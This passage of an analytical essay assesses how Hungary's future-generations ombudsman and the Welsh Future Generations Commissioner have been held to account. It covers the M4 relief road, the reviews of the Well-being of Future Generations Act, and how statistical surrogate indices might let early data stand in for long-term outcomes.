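Fülöp could do more than give advice. According to Krajnyák, he could call on any person or company illegally damaging the environment to stop. If that failed, he could ask a court to order them to stop and repair the damage. He could also challenge laws before the Constitutional Court. Krajnyák adds that he seldom used his powers against polluters, because they overlapped with the work of the environmental authorities and could have made him less independent of the government. As with Shoham's delays, we can't tell from the record how many polluters gave in because he might have used these powers.

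In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp puts the caseload at about 200 substantial complaints a year from citizens and campaign groups. He calls his approach to representing the unborn pragmatic. He argues that local communities know their own environmental problems best and that open discussion filters out selfish and short-sighted interests. He also thinks people today have more responsibility for the near future than the distant one, because later generations will share responsibility for what comes after them.

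This gave Fülöp clients who could reply, which advocates for the unborn usually lack. A village that complained about a polluting factory could tell him that his solution hadn't worked. But complaints come only from living people who are unhappy, so the office would get none about silt that slowly fills a reservoir and bothers nobody for decades. Fülöp's office tried to make up for this by looking for new problems itself, for example by studying alternative indicators of social development.

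Fülöp says that his office found satisfying solutions for most individual complaints and that the government accepted many of its legislative proposals in whole or in part. These are his own assessments. They are useful, but they measure whether complainants were satisfied and whether the government agreed, and neither group includes people from future generations.

### The constitution that kept his words and ended his office

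After a landslide victory in 2010, the Fidesz-KDNP coalition had enough votes to write a new constitution alone. Fülöp asked the drafters to include several principles of environmental law, such as precaution and the rule that polluters pay, and to mention the interests of future generations. He also argued against merging the separate ombudsmen into one office. He said that environmental cases involve transport, energy, planning and much else, and that a subordinate inside a hierarchy could not analyse them properly.

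Hungary's 2011 constitution did not include the principles in the form Fülöp had proposed, but it mentions future generations several times. Article P obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for them, including farmland, forests and water. Krajnyák counts this as a success for Fülöp. It may be, but the drafters might have written something similar without him.

The same constitution ended his independent office. On 1 January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, with one deputy for future generations and another for national minorities. The official notes on the constitution don't explain why this was necessary. Academic supporters of the change argued that separate ombudsmen might interpret the law differently and clash.

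The deputy has a wider subject than Fülöp had, because the constitution speaks of the interests of future generations while the earlier law mainly concerned the right to a healthy environment. The deputy's powers are weaker, though. Only the Commissioner can open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court, so the deputy has to ask the Commissioner to act. The deputy also cannot take polluters to court, as Fülöp could. The one safeguard is a comply-or-explain rule, which requires the Commissioner to give reasons in his annual report to parliament if he refuses a request from the deputy.

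Fülöp had already asked the Constitutional Court to review the merger. Once the merger took effect, the new Commissioner became his legal successor and inherited the case. The Commissioner, who had gained from the merger, did not want to continue the case, so the court rejected it in June 2012.

Fülöp left in August 2012, with almost two years of his original term to run. He doesn't explain why in the interview, but he says that there had been an attempt to abolish the office, and that hundreds of campaign groups, along with religious organisations and some politicians, helped to save it as a deputy's post. This bears out Graham Smith's advice that such offices should build public support, though that support didn't preserve the office's independence.

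### Two views of the deputy

Debisso and Szabó give a favourable account of the deputy's work. They say the deputy can act independently in his own field and that the Commissioner has never refused to open an investigation he asked for. In 2020 the deputy and the Commissioner published 13 joint reports, on matters such as noise, waste and air quality.

The most impressive evidence is a Constitutional Court ruling. In 2017 the deputy told several parliamentary committees that an amendment to the forest law was unconstitutional because it put economic uses ahead of conservation. Parliament passed it unchanged. At the deputy's request, the Commissioner challenged the amendment in court, and in July 2020 the court found several parts of it unconstitutional.

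Krajnyák describes a similar case about groundwater. In 2018 the court examined a law that would have let people drill wells and use the water without limit. The President of the Republic brought the case, drawing on the deputy's arguments. The court cited those arguments when it ruled the law unconstitutional. Campaign groups and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences also supported the challenge, so it is hard to say how much difference the deputy made.

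The groundwater case shows how a court can protect future generations without a forecast. Since 1994, Hungary's Constitutional Court has held that the state may not lower the existing level of environmental protection unless another right or constitutional principle requires it. Judges apply this rule by comparing the new law with the old one, so they don't need to know how much water people will have in 2120 or who those people will be. But the rule is of little use where existing protection is too weak. The court could use it to stop a ministry from removing a reservoir's sediment outlets, but probably not to make the ministry build them.

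Credit is even harder to assign when parliament rejects an idea and the government later adopts something like it. In 2016 the deputy proposed planting a tree for every newborn child. Parliament rejected this, but in 2020 the government announced that it would plant ten trees for every baby. A verifier would have recorded a failure in 2016 and might have recorded a success in 2020, without any evidence that the deputy had caused the government's decision.

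Szabó had been the deputy himself. When the article appeared, he was a judge of the Constitutional Court, whose rulings are the article's best evidence, and Debisso was a political adviser at the Ministry of Justice. Their positions don't make their facts wrong, but they chose the cases. All the cases date from after the merger, so they can't show whether the deputy does better or worse than Fülöp did. The Commissioner approved all of the deputy's requests, which may mean that the Commissioner was supportive or that the deputy had learned not to ask for what he wouldn't get.

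*The last piece of the puzzle*, published in 2024 by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, is much more critical. The committee treats the merger as an early step in a government campaign to take over the institutions that could check it. It says the reform abolished the autonomy of the specialised ombudsmen. The ruling majority chose a new Commissioner in 2019, and the committee says his earlier links with the Prime Minister made human rights groups fear he would avoid politically sensitive cases.

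In 2021 the accreditation committee of an international alliance of human rights institutions also found that he had not spoken out effectively on subjects such as refugees, ethnic minorities and the independence of judges. He declined three alternative dates for an interview, and in 2022 the alliance downgraded the office from A to B status for lack of independence.

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee also gives an example of the Commissioner's office following a rule but defeating its purpose. A panel of outside organisations that advises him on preventing ill-treatment in detention must meet at least twice a year, so that its members can influence the year's work. In 2020 he called both meetings on consecutive days in December, too late for that purpose, but an audit that only counted meetings would have found no breach.

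But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's detailed chapters cover detention, discrimination and complaints against the police. They are evidence about the Commissioner, on whom the deputy depends, and don't assess the deputy's own cases. Both accounts could therefore be right. A Commissioner who stays silent about refugees may still let his deputy defend forests, because that does the government less political harm.

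The rulings on forests and wells are evidence that the deputy's role was more than decorative, since both went against laws parliament had passed. They don't show what he would have done about a project the government cared about more. To find out, someone would have to list the main long-term disputes since 2012, not just his successes, and see which ones he stayed out of.

In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed the government that had carried out the merger. The new ruling party, Tisza, holds 141 of the 199 seats, according to Swissinfo's *El nuevo Gobierno de Hungría crea una oficina para recuperar bienes malversados* (2026). That is more than two thirds, so Tisza could elect the next deputy or restore the independent commissioner without any other party's votes. By late July it had forced out the president and filled a seat on the Constitutional Court, but it isn't clear whether it has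 changed the ombudsman's office. Amnesty International complained that Tisza chose the new judge alone and without consultation, as the old government had done. A restored commissioner's independence would still depend on a majority that could remove it.

### Why survival is a poor measure

How long an office lasts may be a poor measure of its worth if the body it checks can close it. The Knesset, which closed the commission after five years, was also the body whose bills Shoham delayed. A builder who could dismiss inspectors would probably dismiss strict ones more often than careless ones, so a long career would be a doubtful recommendation for an inspector. An AI steward would be in a similar position if the ministry it criticised could have it retrained or replaced.

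An office's survival is weak evidence that it serves future generations well. Suppose there are 100 offices and half of them are good. If parliaments close 25 of the good offices, because these get in the way, and only 15 of the poor ones, a surviving office has a 42% chance of being good, down from 50%. If parliaments mainly notice waste, and close 15 good offices and 25 poor ones, the chance rises to 58%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and two countries are far too few to find out. Even if we knew, survival would move the estimate by only eight percentage points in these examples. Anyone who ranks offices higher for lasting longer has to assume that the second case is the usual one.

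The reasons for the sanction also differed between the two countries. In Israel, members complained about the commission itself. In Hungary, the government merged several ombudsmen at once, and it might have included Fülöp's office whatever the quality of its work. The merger is therefore even weaker evidence about his performance than the Israeli repeal is about Shoham's. It also doesn't show that he was punished for defending future generations.

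Abolition doesn't prove that an office did good work either, because some offices deserve to close. The Israeli members who objected to interference were not necessarily short-sighted, since voters had elected them and not Shoham.

Survival still matters, because a closed office can't give advice. The Israeli commission had barely five years to learn its job, and its deputy told Kopča that its abolition was the main obstacle it had faced. This is a reason to want good offices to last, but it doesn't help anyone tell which offices are good.

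An office's work can also outlast the office. The sentence in the Coastline Act didn't depend on the commission's survival, and Hungarian judges have relied on Article P to reject laws long after Fülöp left. If those provisions protect anyone in 2120, the two offices may deserve some of the credit, even though parliaments closed or demoted them.

Such an office is also hard to protect from parliament by law. Israel's rules on dismissal didn't help once the post was empty, nor did Fülöp's six-year term once the constitution had changed. Even the Welsh commissioner's protections against the government of the day rest on an act that a later act could repeal. Stronger protection would make advocates less dependent on the people they criticise, but it would also make bad advocates harder to remove.

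A verifier judging Shoham's work could start with his 145 position papers. Shoham left office about twenty years ago, long enough to compare some of his predictions with what happened. The comparison would be slow and would cover only the first part of the period he was supposed to consider, but it would assess his advice rather than the Knesset's tolerance for it.

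## The case record of Wales

The Welsh office has lasted about twice as long as Israel's. Sophie Howe was the first Future Generations Commissioner, and Derek Walker took over in 2023. Auditors, politicians and the commissioners have written a great deal about the first ten years. Their evidence bears on both how the Commissioner holds public bodies to account and who holds the Commissioner to account.

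Most of the Welsh record concerns the public bodies, so a verifier can't simply use it to grade the Commissioner. A good commissioner may have to deal with stubborn health boards, and a council may improve for reasons unrelated to the Commissioner.

### How the Commissioner checks public bodies

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 now applies to 55 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). They include councils, health boards and the Welsh Government. Each body must set well-being objectives and contribute as much as it can to seven national goals, including a prosperous Wales, a resilient Wales and a globally responsible Wales. It must also meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and apply the five ways of working.

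Public bodies choose their own objectives and don't have to involve the Commissioner in drafting them, so a cautious council can promise only what it already planned to do. The Commissioner must then monitor how far they meet these objectives, which is a large part of his job. His office analysed 238 objectives and 2,155 steps towards them in 2024-25, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). But in evidence for the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act by members of the Welsh parliament, the Commissioner, Derek Walker, said that public bodies have no common framework for setting and measuring objectives, and that this made it "impossible" to assess their progress.

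The Commissioner mostly gives advice. The Commissioner's strongest power is a review under section 20 of the Act, which investigates how a public body takes account of the long term. The body must take part and supply evidence. If the Commissioner then makes recommendations, the body must either follow them or publish its reasons for not doing so. Walker told the committee that this was "not a strong power", but the strongest he had.

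The committee counted two such reviews in ten years, both by Howe. In one, she examined how nine public bodies spent £6.3 billion a year on building projects, goods and services. The news site Wales247 reports that she concluded they often did not spend it in the interests of future generations.

In the other review, in 2022, Howe examined the Welsh Government itself. Her staff read its documents and held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others. *The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* reports that she found plenty of enthusiasm for the Act, but thought its success so far owed more to leadership and commitment than to established processes. Her only recommendation was that the government publish an improvement plan with deadlines and report on it every year.

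In *WQ98173* (2026), a reply to a written question in the Senedd, the minister responsible for the Act wrote that the Commissioner's reviews had "driven system change" and had embedded the Act in the processes they examined. She also called the Commissioner's work a leading factor in a 2023 procurement duty. But the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything.

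A verifier can easily check whether the government published a plan. But the plan helps people in 2120 only if officials work differently, their policies improve as a result, and later governments keep those policies. The minister's praise is weak evidence of any of this, because a government that has just been reviewed has an interest in saying it learned from the review.

Howe also told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. Like Shoham's power to delay bills, such threats may leave no written record. Walker didn't start his first section 20 review until July 2026. It concerns energy policy, and Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* describes its aim as a faster move to renewable energy with more benefits for local communities.

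### Who checks the Commissioner

The First Minister appoints the Commissioner, and the Welsh Government provides the budget. The government is also one of the bodies the Commissioner monitors, so it has considerable power over its own critic. Before her appointment, Howe was a special adviser to two First Ministers, as she mentions in her *Proof of evidence* to a public inquiry. This doesn't show that she was partial, and at the inquiry she opposed the government's plan for a motorway.

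Control of the budget may matter more than the appointment. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office gets about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. A section 20 review costs extra. Howe's office used to save reserves for the years in which it planned one, but Walker said a change in accounting rules had ended this. He now depends on ministers to fund his reviews of public bodies, and ministers are themselves subject to review. The committee called this unacceptable and saw a risk that the Commissioner's advice would be less candid.

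The Senedd's role is to question the Commissioner, which its Equality and Social Justice Committee does at an annual scrutiny session. The Commissioner gave evidence there in June 2024. The committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, but the government controls most of the possible consequences. A commissioner who impressed the Senedd but annoyed ministers would still depend on those ministers for funding.

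The Auditor General for Wales has more detailed powers. Under Schedule 2 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, he may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively the Commissioner's office uses its resources. He must first consult the Senedd's Public Accounts Committee, and he must publish his findings. But he may not question the merits of the Commissioner's policy objectives, which is the most important issue.

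Suppose a commissioner spends £100,000 on a campaign against a reservoir. The Auditor General could ask whether a cheaper campaign would have done as much and whether the campaign influenced ministers, but not whether people in 2120 would have been glad of the water. A commissioner could therefore do very well in this audit after stopping a reservoir that the country badly needed.

The rule makes sense because an auditor knows no more than anyone else about what people in 2120 will want, and one who could overrule the Commissioner's objectives would in effect become a second guardian of future generations. But the rule leaves only politicians to judge whether the Commissioner is pursuing the right things, and the case for such an office starts from doubts about their long-term judgement.

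Walker has also set up what he calls a performance management framework "on which I can be measured and held to account". The figures in his 2024–25 report include 540 requests for advice, 9.4% more than the year before, and 88 pieces of media coverage. The office also held 39 training sessions and events for more than 2,400 people, who rated the sessions an average of 6.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. These figures measure activity and trainee satisfaction, so an office that taught poor long-term planning in an enjoyable way could score equally well.

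The report also describes some changes as "a direct result of our advice", such as a new requirement that health boards show how they use their resources to prevent illness. This attribution is closer to what a verifier needs, though it is the office's own opinion of its influence.

Walker's 2025–26 report opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050. She thanks today's decision-makers for clean air and tells them they made her life better. Walker writes that people can only truly understand the future if they imagine themselves looking back from it, and this may be a good way to get officials to think about 2050. But the foreword isn't evidence that the Commissioner has done his job well, because he published it himself, and another author could have made Ameerah complain about traffic jams and a lack of jobs.

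### Who stopped the M4 relief road?

Supporters of the Act often point to the M4 relief road. The M4 gets badly congested around Newport, and the Welsh Government wanted to build a 14-mile, six-lane motorway south of the city. Its preferred line, the "black route", crossed the Gwent Levels, an area with protected wildlife.

Howe argued that the plan was at odds with the Act. The government called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted" in its closing submission to the public inquiry (Clark 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). The inspector sided with the government on the road, finding the scheme to be in the public interest and the environmental objections overstated (Emily Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*).

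In June 2019 the new First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road anyway, after the government had spent more than £100 million on it. According to Price, the estimated cost had risen to over £1.6 billion, and Drakeford ruled that the road would do irreversible damage to the Levels. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed the "brave decision" and repeated Howe's view that the black route was a short-term, 20th-century solution.

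Howe had campaigned against the road, but her office may not deserve the credit for its cancellation. Clark (2019) reports in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that within weeks of the decision, Howe was arranging a meeting with the government about fundamental differences in how they read the Act. The government had dropped the road without accepting her interpretation of the law. She may still have influenced Drakeford by making people think harder about the Levels.

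People involved in the decision or with an interest in the outcome now give different explanations. In October 2026 Walker said the Act had helped to protect the habitats and spare future generations huge costs. Ken Skates, a former transport minister who now leads Welsh Labour, told the Senedd that the cost had been "prohibitive" when the government was preparing for a no-deal Brexit, according to Groves in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*. Each explanation suits the person who gives it. Walker wants to show that the Act works, while Skates now wants a relief road and can more easily argue that the finances have changed than that the wetland has.

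Drakeford's own reasons are better evidence because he gave them at the time, but he gave two: the cost and the harm to the Levels. If the cost alone would have made him cancel the road, Howe's campaign made no difference to the result. Her arguments may have been decisive if he would have paid £1.6 billion for a road that did no harm to the Levels.

Suppose the cost and Brexit alone gave the road a 60% chance of cancellation, and Howe's campaign raised it to 80%. First Ministers would then cancel 80 out of 100 such roads. If the campaign never caused a road to be built that would otherwise have been cancelled, 60 of those 80 would have been cancelled anyway, and the campaign was responsible for the other 20, or a quarter. If the chance without the campaign was 20% instead, it was responsible for three quarters. Nobody can tell from one cancelled road which of these is closer to the truth.

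Even if Howe did stop the road, she may have been wrong to. Opponents of the road argue that it would generate more traffic and that new stations would serve Newport better. But the congestion remains, and the price has risen. Mansfield, in *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*, cites a report that a relief road could now cost around £3 billion, nearly twice the 2019 figure, though some of the increase must be inflation. The planning system also no longer protects the old route, so new buildings could make a road there harder or more expensive to build. The delay will have been costly if Wales eventually builds the road. Otherwise, people in 2120 will have the Levels, though they may or may not think keeping them was worth the traffic.

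By October 2026 Welsh politicians had reopened the question. Plaid Cymru had won power from Labour in May, and in June its deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, ruled out the black route. Thomas reports in *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road 'off the table'* that Hooper gave the Gwent Levels as a key reason. In early October Hooper announced an 18-month study of other road-based solutions, after which the government would choose one, according to the Welsh Government's *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport*. Before the announcement Walker had warned that any new plan must "again pass the future generations test".

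On 21 October the Senedd passed a Labour motion calling for work to begin on "an appropriate relief road", with support from Reform UK and the Conservatives. In June 2025 Labour and Plaid Cymru had defeated a Conservative motion to revive the scheme. As late as March 2026 the Labour First Minister, Eluned Morgan, hoped that new railway stations would make the road unnecessary (Owen, 2026, *First Minister rules out M4 relief road funding*).

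If approval by the Senedd is the measure, Howe was right in the summer of 2025 and wrong sixteen months later. In between, there had been an election and one party had changed its mind, but the interests of people in 2120 can have changed very little.

### Two reviews after ten years

The M4 is a single decision. In 2025 and 2026 two bodies looked at the Act as a whole.

The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, published *No Time to Lose* in April 2025. His office, Audit Wales, says it summarises five years of work on how public bodies apply the Act in housing, health and social care, the climate and nature emergency, and functions such as financial planning. The report draws on examinations of actual organisations rather than on opinion alone. But the Act limits those examinations to how bodies follow the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps to meet them.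 Crompton told the Senedd committee that he would like to look more broadly at how bodies meet the legislation.

He found that public bodies were having different conversations and sometimes making different decisions because of the Act. Other bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and the health system had "some way to go". He concluded overall, in Audit Wales's summary, that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He had already called in 2020 for a review of the Act, and wrote that the government had not acted on this as he had hoped.

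This seems to contradict the minister's claim that the Commissioner's reviews had driven system change. Both could be true, since the minister was writing about the processes Howe had examined and Crompton about the whole public sector. But a reader who saw only the minister's answer would get much too favourable an impression.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee took evidence from May to December 2025. It received 59 written submissions, questioned witnesses on five days and ran an engagement programme with nearly 350 members of the public. Its report was critical, although three of its six members, including the chair, belonged to Labour, which was then in government. The committee found pockets of good practice, but also slow implementation and low public awareness, and wrote that rhetoric about the Act had too often not matched what people saw in daily life.

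It had more trouble establishing cause and effect. Several witnesses, including the Institute of Welsh Affairs, the Welsh Language Commissioner and Howe herself, pointed out that it is hard to show that a public body made a decision because of the Act. A health board that spends more on prevention may be following the Act, or it may be trying to save money on treating diabetes. The pandemic, Brexit and the rising cost of living all happened in the same ten years, and any of them could have hidden or caused an improvement.

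A better evaluation might be possible. Eight more bodies came under the Act in 2024, and researchers could check whether their planning changed more afterwards than that of bodies already covered. They could also compare Welsh councils with similar ones in England. Both comparisons would be imperfect because the group of new bodies is small, ministers chose which ones to add, and organisations outside the Act, such as the Football Association of Wales, have started using it voluntarily. But even a rough comparison would be better evidence than asking people whether they think the Act has helped.

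The Welsh Government brought in a research fellow to design an evaluation that would probably take several years, but it wouldn't commit a future government to carrying it out. Walker told the committee he would have expected to be much more closely involved in the design. He knows where the data are, but an office shouldn't have too much say in how researchers measure its own success.

The committee also asked whether the Act was value for money. Crompton said he had not assessed this and that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible. The association of Welsh councils split the issue into two questions, whether the costs were worthwhile compared with not having the Act, and whether what public bodies did because of it saved money or brought other benefits. Answering either requires an estimate of what would have happened without the Act. Some witnesses objected to asking about value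 for money because short-term financial measures can't capture long-term benefits. They have a point, but it is hard to hold an office to account if no evidence could ever show that it costs too much for the good it does.

Witnesses agreed more widely that the Commissioner personally offers good value. Many who thought so run public bodies or charities that work with his office, and his advice costs them little. The Institute of Welsh Affairs was more cautious and suggested that auditors or another Senedd committee should examine how the office's spending leads to results. The law already lets the Auditor General do this, as long as he does not question the objectives.

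The institute also warned of "future-generations washing", which means using the language of the Act while continuing to act against it. Climate Cymru, an environmental network, made a similar complaint about box-ticking. Verifiers should take this seriously, because the longer an Act is in force, the better officials know which phrases auditors look for. A council that wrote badly about the long term in 2017 and writes well about it now may have changed only its wording.

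Both Crompton and Walker wanted more money for prevention, and Walker wanted the government to ring-fence it. The government refused, arguing that ring-fencing would reduce public bodies' control over their own budgets and that prevention should influence every decision. The committee examined the second argument and rejected it, but the government kept its policy. The exchange shows that publishing the reasons for a decision can expose it to criticism, though the criticism may not change it.

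### Can anyone enforce the Act?

In 2019 some parents tried to use the Act in court to challenge Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. They argued that the council had ignored the effect on the community. The council replied that the Act imposes general duties and gives individuals no right to sue. Local Government Lawyer reported the case, *R (B) v Neath Port Talbot CBC*, in *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council*.

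Mrs Justice Lambert refused to let the challenge proceed. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* quotes her view that the duty was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and applied to a class of people rather than to individuals. She therefore thought judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. She added that the council had complied with the Act in any case, because the closure was "not inconsistent" with its well-being objectives. The council had some advantage in this argument because it wrote those objectives itself.

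A single High Court judge made this decision at an early stage of the case, and another court could disagree. Howe took legal advice but didn't intervene, because the case would set no precedent and her resources were limited. Caer Smyth, a legal academic, told the Senedd committee that judges might still enforce some procedural duties in the Act, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. They would then review how a public body reached its decision, rather than whether the decision was good for future generations.

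Opponents of the M4 relief road had also hoped to challenge it under the Act, but the parents lost their case about three months before Drakeford cancelled the road. Fear of losing a similar case is therefore unlikely to explain his decision.

Hungary's Constitutional Court had an easier task when it struck down the laws on forests and wells, because it could compare the new protection with the old. Wales's goals give a judge no such baseline. Supporters could defend the relief road as part of a prosperous Wales and opponents could attack it as a threat to a resilient one, and the Act doesn't rank the two goals.

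Many witnesses told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the Act lacks enforcement powers. Walker's deputy described him as a "promoter", the weakest of three kinds of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who can enforce legal standards. The Children's Commissioner champions a particular group whose rights are usually set out in a declaration. As a promoter, the Future Generations Commissioner is more like a coach whose advice public bodies can ignore.

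Representatives of the health service and some councils opposed stricter enforcement because they feared it would replace cooperation with mere compliance. Howe, Crompton and Jane Davidson, the former minister who first proposed the Act, broadly supported the current model. Two academics warned the committee that if the commissioner were very powerful, the office might be abolished, as Israel's was. The warning is fair, though the Knesset had other complaints about Shoham, Israel's commissioner, besides his powers.

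The committee chose a middle course in recommendation 7, asking the next government to strengthen accountability and to consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals. That power would give future generations a representative in court, which the parents of Cymer Afan could not be. But it wouldn't make the goals less vague, and a judge who thinks a duty is too general for courts to enforce may think so whoever brings the case.

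Howe suggested narrower powers to follow up section 20 reviews formally and to go to court if a public body failed to comply with what a review required. A judge could handle that more easily. If a body promised to publish an improvement plan by June and still hasn't by September, the court can establish the failure without predicting what people will want in 2120.

In Recommendation 8, the committee asked ministers to fix the accounting problem in the short term so that the Commissioner's office could save up for reviews again. In the longer term, it wanted the government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner. It wanted this change in place by early 2029, in time for the next Commissioner.

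The move would end the awkward arrangement in which ministers fund investigations of themselves. But Israel and Hungary show that a parliament can also turn against an office it has created. In October 2026 most of the members who voted wanted a relief road, while the government had at least ruled out the route that Walker's office opposed most. A commissioner funded by that Senedd might have found it harder to defend the Gwent Levels than one funded by ministers. Which arrangement is safer depends on who is in power, but the law has to work under every government and every Senedd.

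The Labour government saw no need for stronger enforcement when the committee questioned it in December 2025, although the minister, Jane Hutt, accepted that a later evaluation could consider the matter. In a March 2026 written statement, Hutt (2026) praised the Commissioner's "constructive challenge". Walker welcomed the committee's report and asked the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future, according to Business News Wales.

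It isn't clear whether the Plaid Cymru government has decided on either recommendation. When Walker published his annual report in July 2026, the First Minister was still responsible for appointing the Commissioner. The committee wanted a wider review of the Act to produce draft findings by June 2027, so the new ministers have some time left.

### A call to pause AI data centres

The Commissioner keeps making decisions that nobody can yet judge. In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until there is national guidance on their use of water, energy and land. Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, also reports a poll commissioned by Walker in which 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on natural resources.

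The poll shows that others share his worry, but it surveyed people alive today, and someone can be concerned about water without wanting a pause. Two school pupils in the article, aged 14 and 15, supported the pause. They will live further into the future than most ministers, and may also want jobs in ten years' time.

If guidance appears soon, it will be hard to say how much Walker contributed, because the Welsh Government told Price that it was already working on a planning policy and would publish an update before the end of the year. It is even harder to judge whether the pause is a good idea. It could protect rivers that Wales will need as the climate warms, but it could also send investment elsewhere and leave later generations poorer, without reducing the water and electricity that data centres use worldwide.

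Walker could make the job easier by recording now what he expects with and without a pause, such as how much water data centres will take from Welsh rivers in the dry summers up to 2035. Someone could then check those numbers while he can still answer for them.

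## Statistical evidence on short-term indicators and long-range forecasts

Wales already has official numbers that could be used to check such forecasts. Under the 2015 Act, ministers must set national indicators to measure progress towards the seven goals, and milestones for what the indicators should show in later years. Ministers laid the current set of 50 indicators before the Senedd in December 2021 (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). They must consult the Commissioner and the other public bodies before they publish or change the list, but they choose the measures by which people judge the government's progress.

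If short-term indicators predicted how people will live in 2120, a verifier could use them to judge an advocate within a few years. Whether they predict this depends on what they measure and how reliably anyone can forecast long-term results from early data.

### Present welfare and what people pass on

According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, the indicators cover topics including healthy lifestyles, pollution, emissions, employment, mental well-being and biodiversity. Employment, mental well-being and healthy lifestyles describe how people in Wales live today, while biodiversity describes part of what they will pass on. If a council lets a developer drain a marsh to build a warehouse, employment may rise and later generations may have less wildlife.

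Higher welfare today may still help people in 2120. Children whose parents have steady work may do better at school and later raise healthier children of their own. But somebody would have to show that this prediction holds over several generations.

Emissions are harder to classify. The indicator measures what a country emits in a year, while the climate in 2120 will depend mostly on the total that has built up by then. If a country emits 40 million tonnes this year and cuts its emissions by 1 million tonnes every year, the indicator improves each year for four decades, but the country still adds 820 million tonnes to the atmosphere. The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* (2025) similarly reports that greenhouse gas emissions continue to fall but the country's ecological footprint remains unsustainable.

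The 17 milestones, which run to 2050, cover 16 of the indicators, according to the Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales 2025* (2025). Officials made 20 assessments of progress towards them, and half showed an improvement since 2015. A verifier can't tell from this what the Act achieved. Ministers also set the milestones only in 2021 and 2022, so some of the improvement may have come before the targets existed.

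Using today's trend in an indicator as evidence about the same indicator in 2050 is a shortcut that companies also take. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls it an "autosurrogate". A company measures a change's short-run effect on some number, perhaps multiplies it by a conversion factor, and treats the answer as the long-run effect on that number. The paper also describes a more careful method, which predicts the long-run result from several kinds of early measurements.

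### When an early measurement can stand in for a late one

Doctors testing a cancer drug often measure the size of patients' tumours because it would take too long to find out how long the patients live. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing who received the treatment must not improve our prediction of the outcome. Two similar patients with the same tumour size must have the same prospects whether or not they took the drug. Tumour size fails this test if the drug also shortens lives by damaging the heart.

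*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The older set covers people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both known, but it need not include information on who was treated. The newer set comes from an experiment with treated and untreated groups whose late outcomes are not yet known.

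The researchers use the older data to work out which late outcome usually follows from given early measurements. They then apply this rule to everyone in the new experiment. The prediction for each person is the surrogate index, which they write as

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what was known about the person beforehand, such as age. The estimated treatment effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

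In the simplest case, the calculation is multiplication and addition. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, each extra point in maths goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 1 percentage point. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points, and the researchers can calculate it years before the pupils finish school.

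The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, or in ways the researchers can adjust for. A lottery takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's condition. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and no hidden factor may drive both.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early measurements and the same background must have the same late outcomes on average in both sets of data.

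Athey and colleagues prove that no one can test these assumptions with the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Anyone who uses the method before the results arrive has to defend the assumptions with other knowledge.

### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a case where they could check the long-term result. In the late 1980s, researchers ran a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people could use the programme and 1,040 could not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

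Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside. They built an index from records of employment, earnings and welfare payments for 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Using this index and only the first six quarters of data from Riverside, they predicted an effect of 6.1 points.

A simpler approach, assuming that the early effect would last, would have overestimated the gains. The programme raised employment by 11.7 points over the first six quarters, nearly twice its average effect over nine years, but the effect then faded. The index allowed for this because people in the other three places had also found early jobs and lost them again. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter and the simpler approach $327, against a true figure of $249.

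The result depends on waiting long enough. With a single quarter of data, the index predicted an effect of only 1.1 points. From the fifth quarter on, its estimates stayed between 5.5 and 6.5, so the result at six quarters wasn't luck. But we know how long to wait only because somebody followed these people for nine years.

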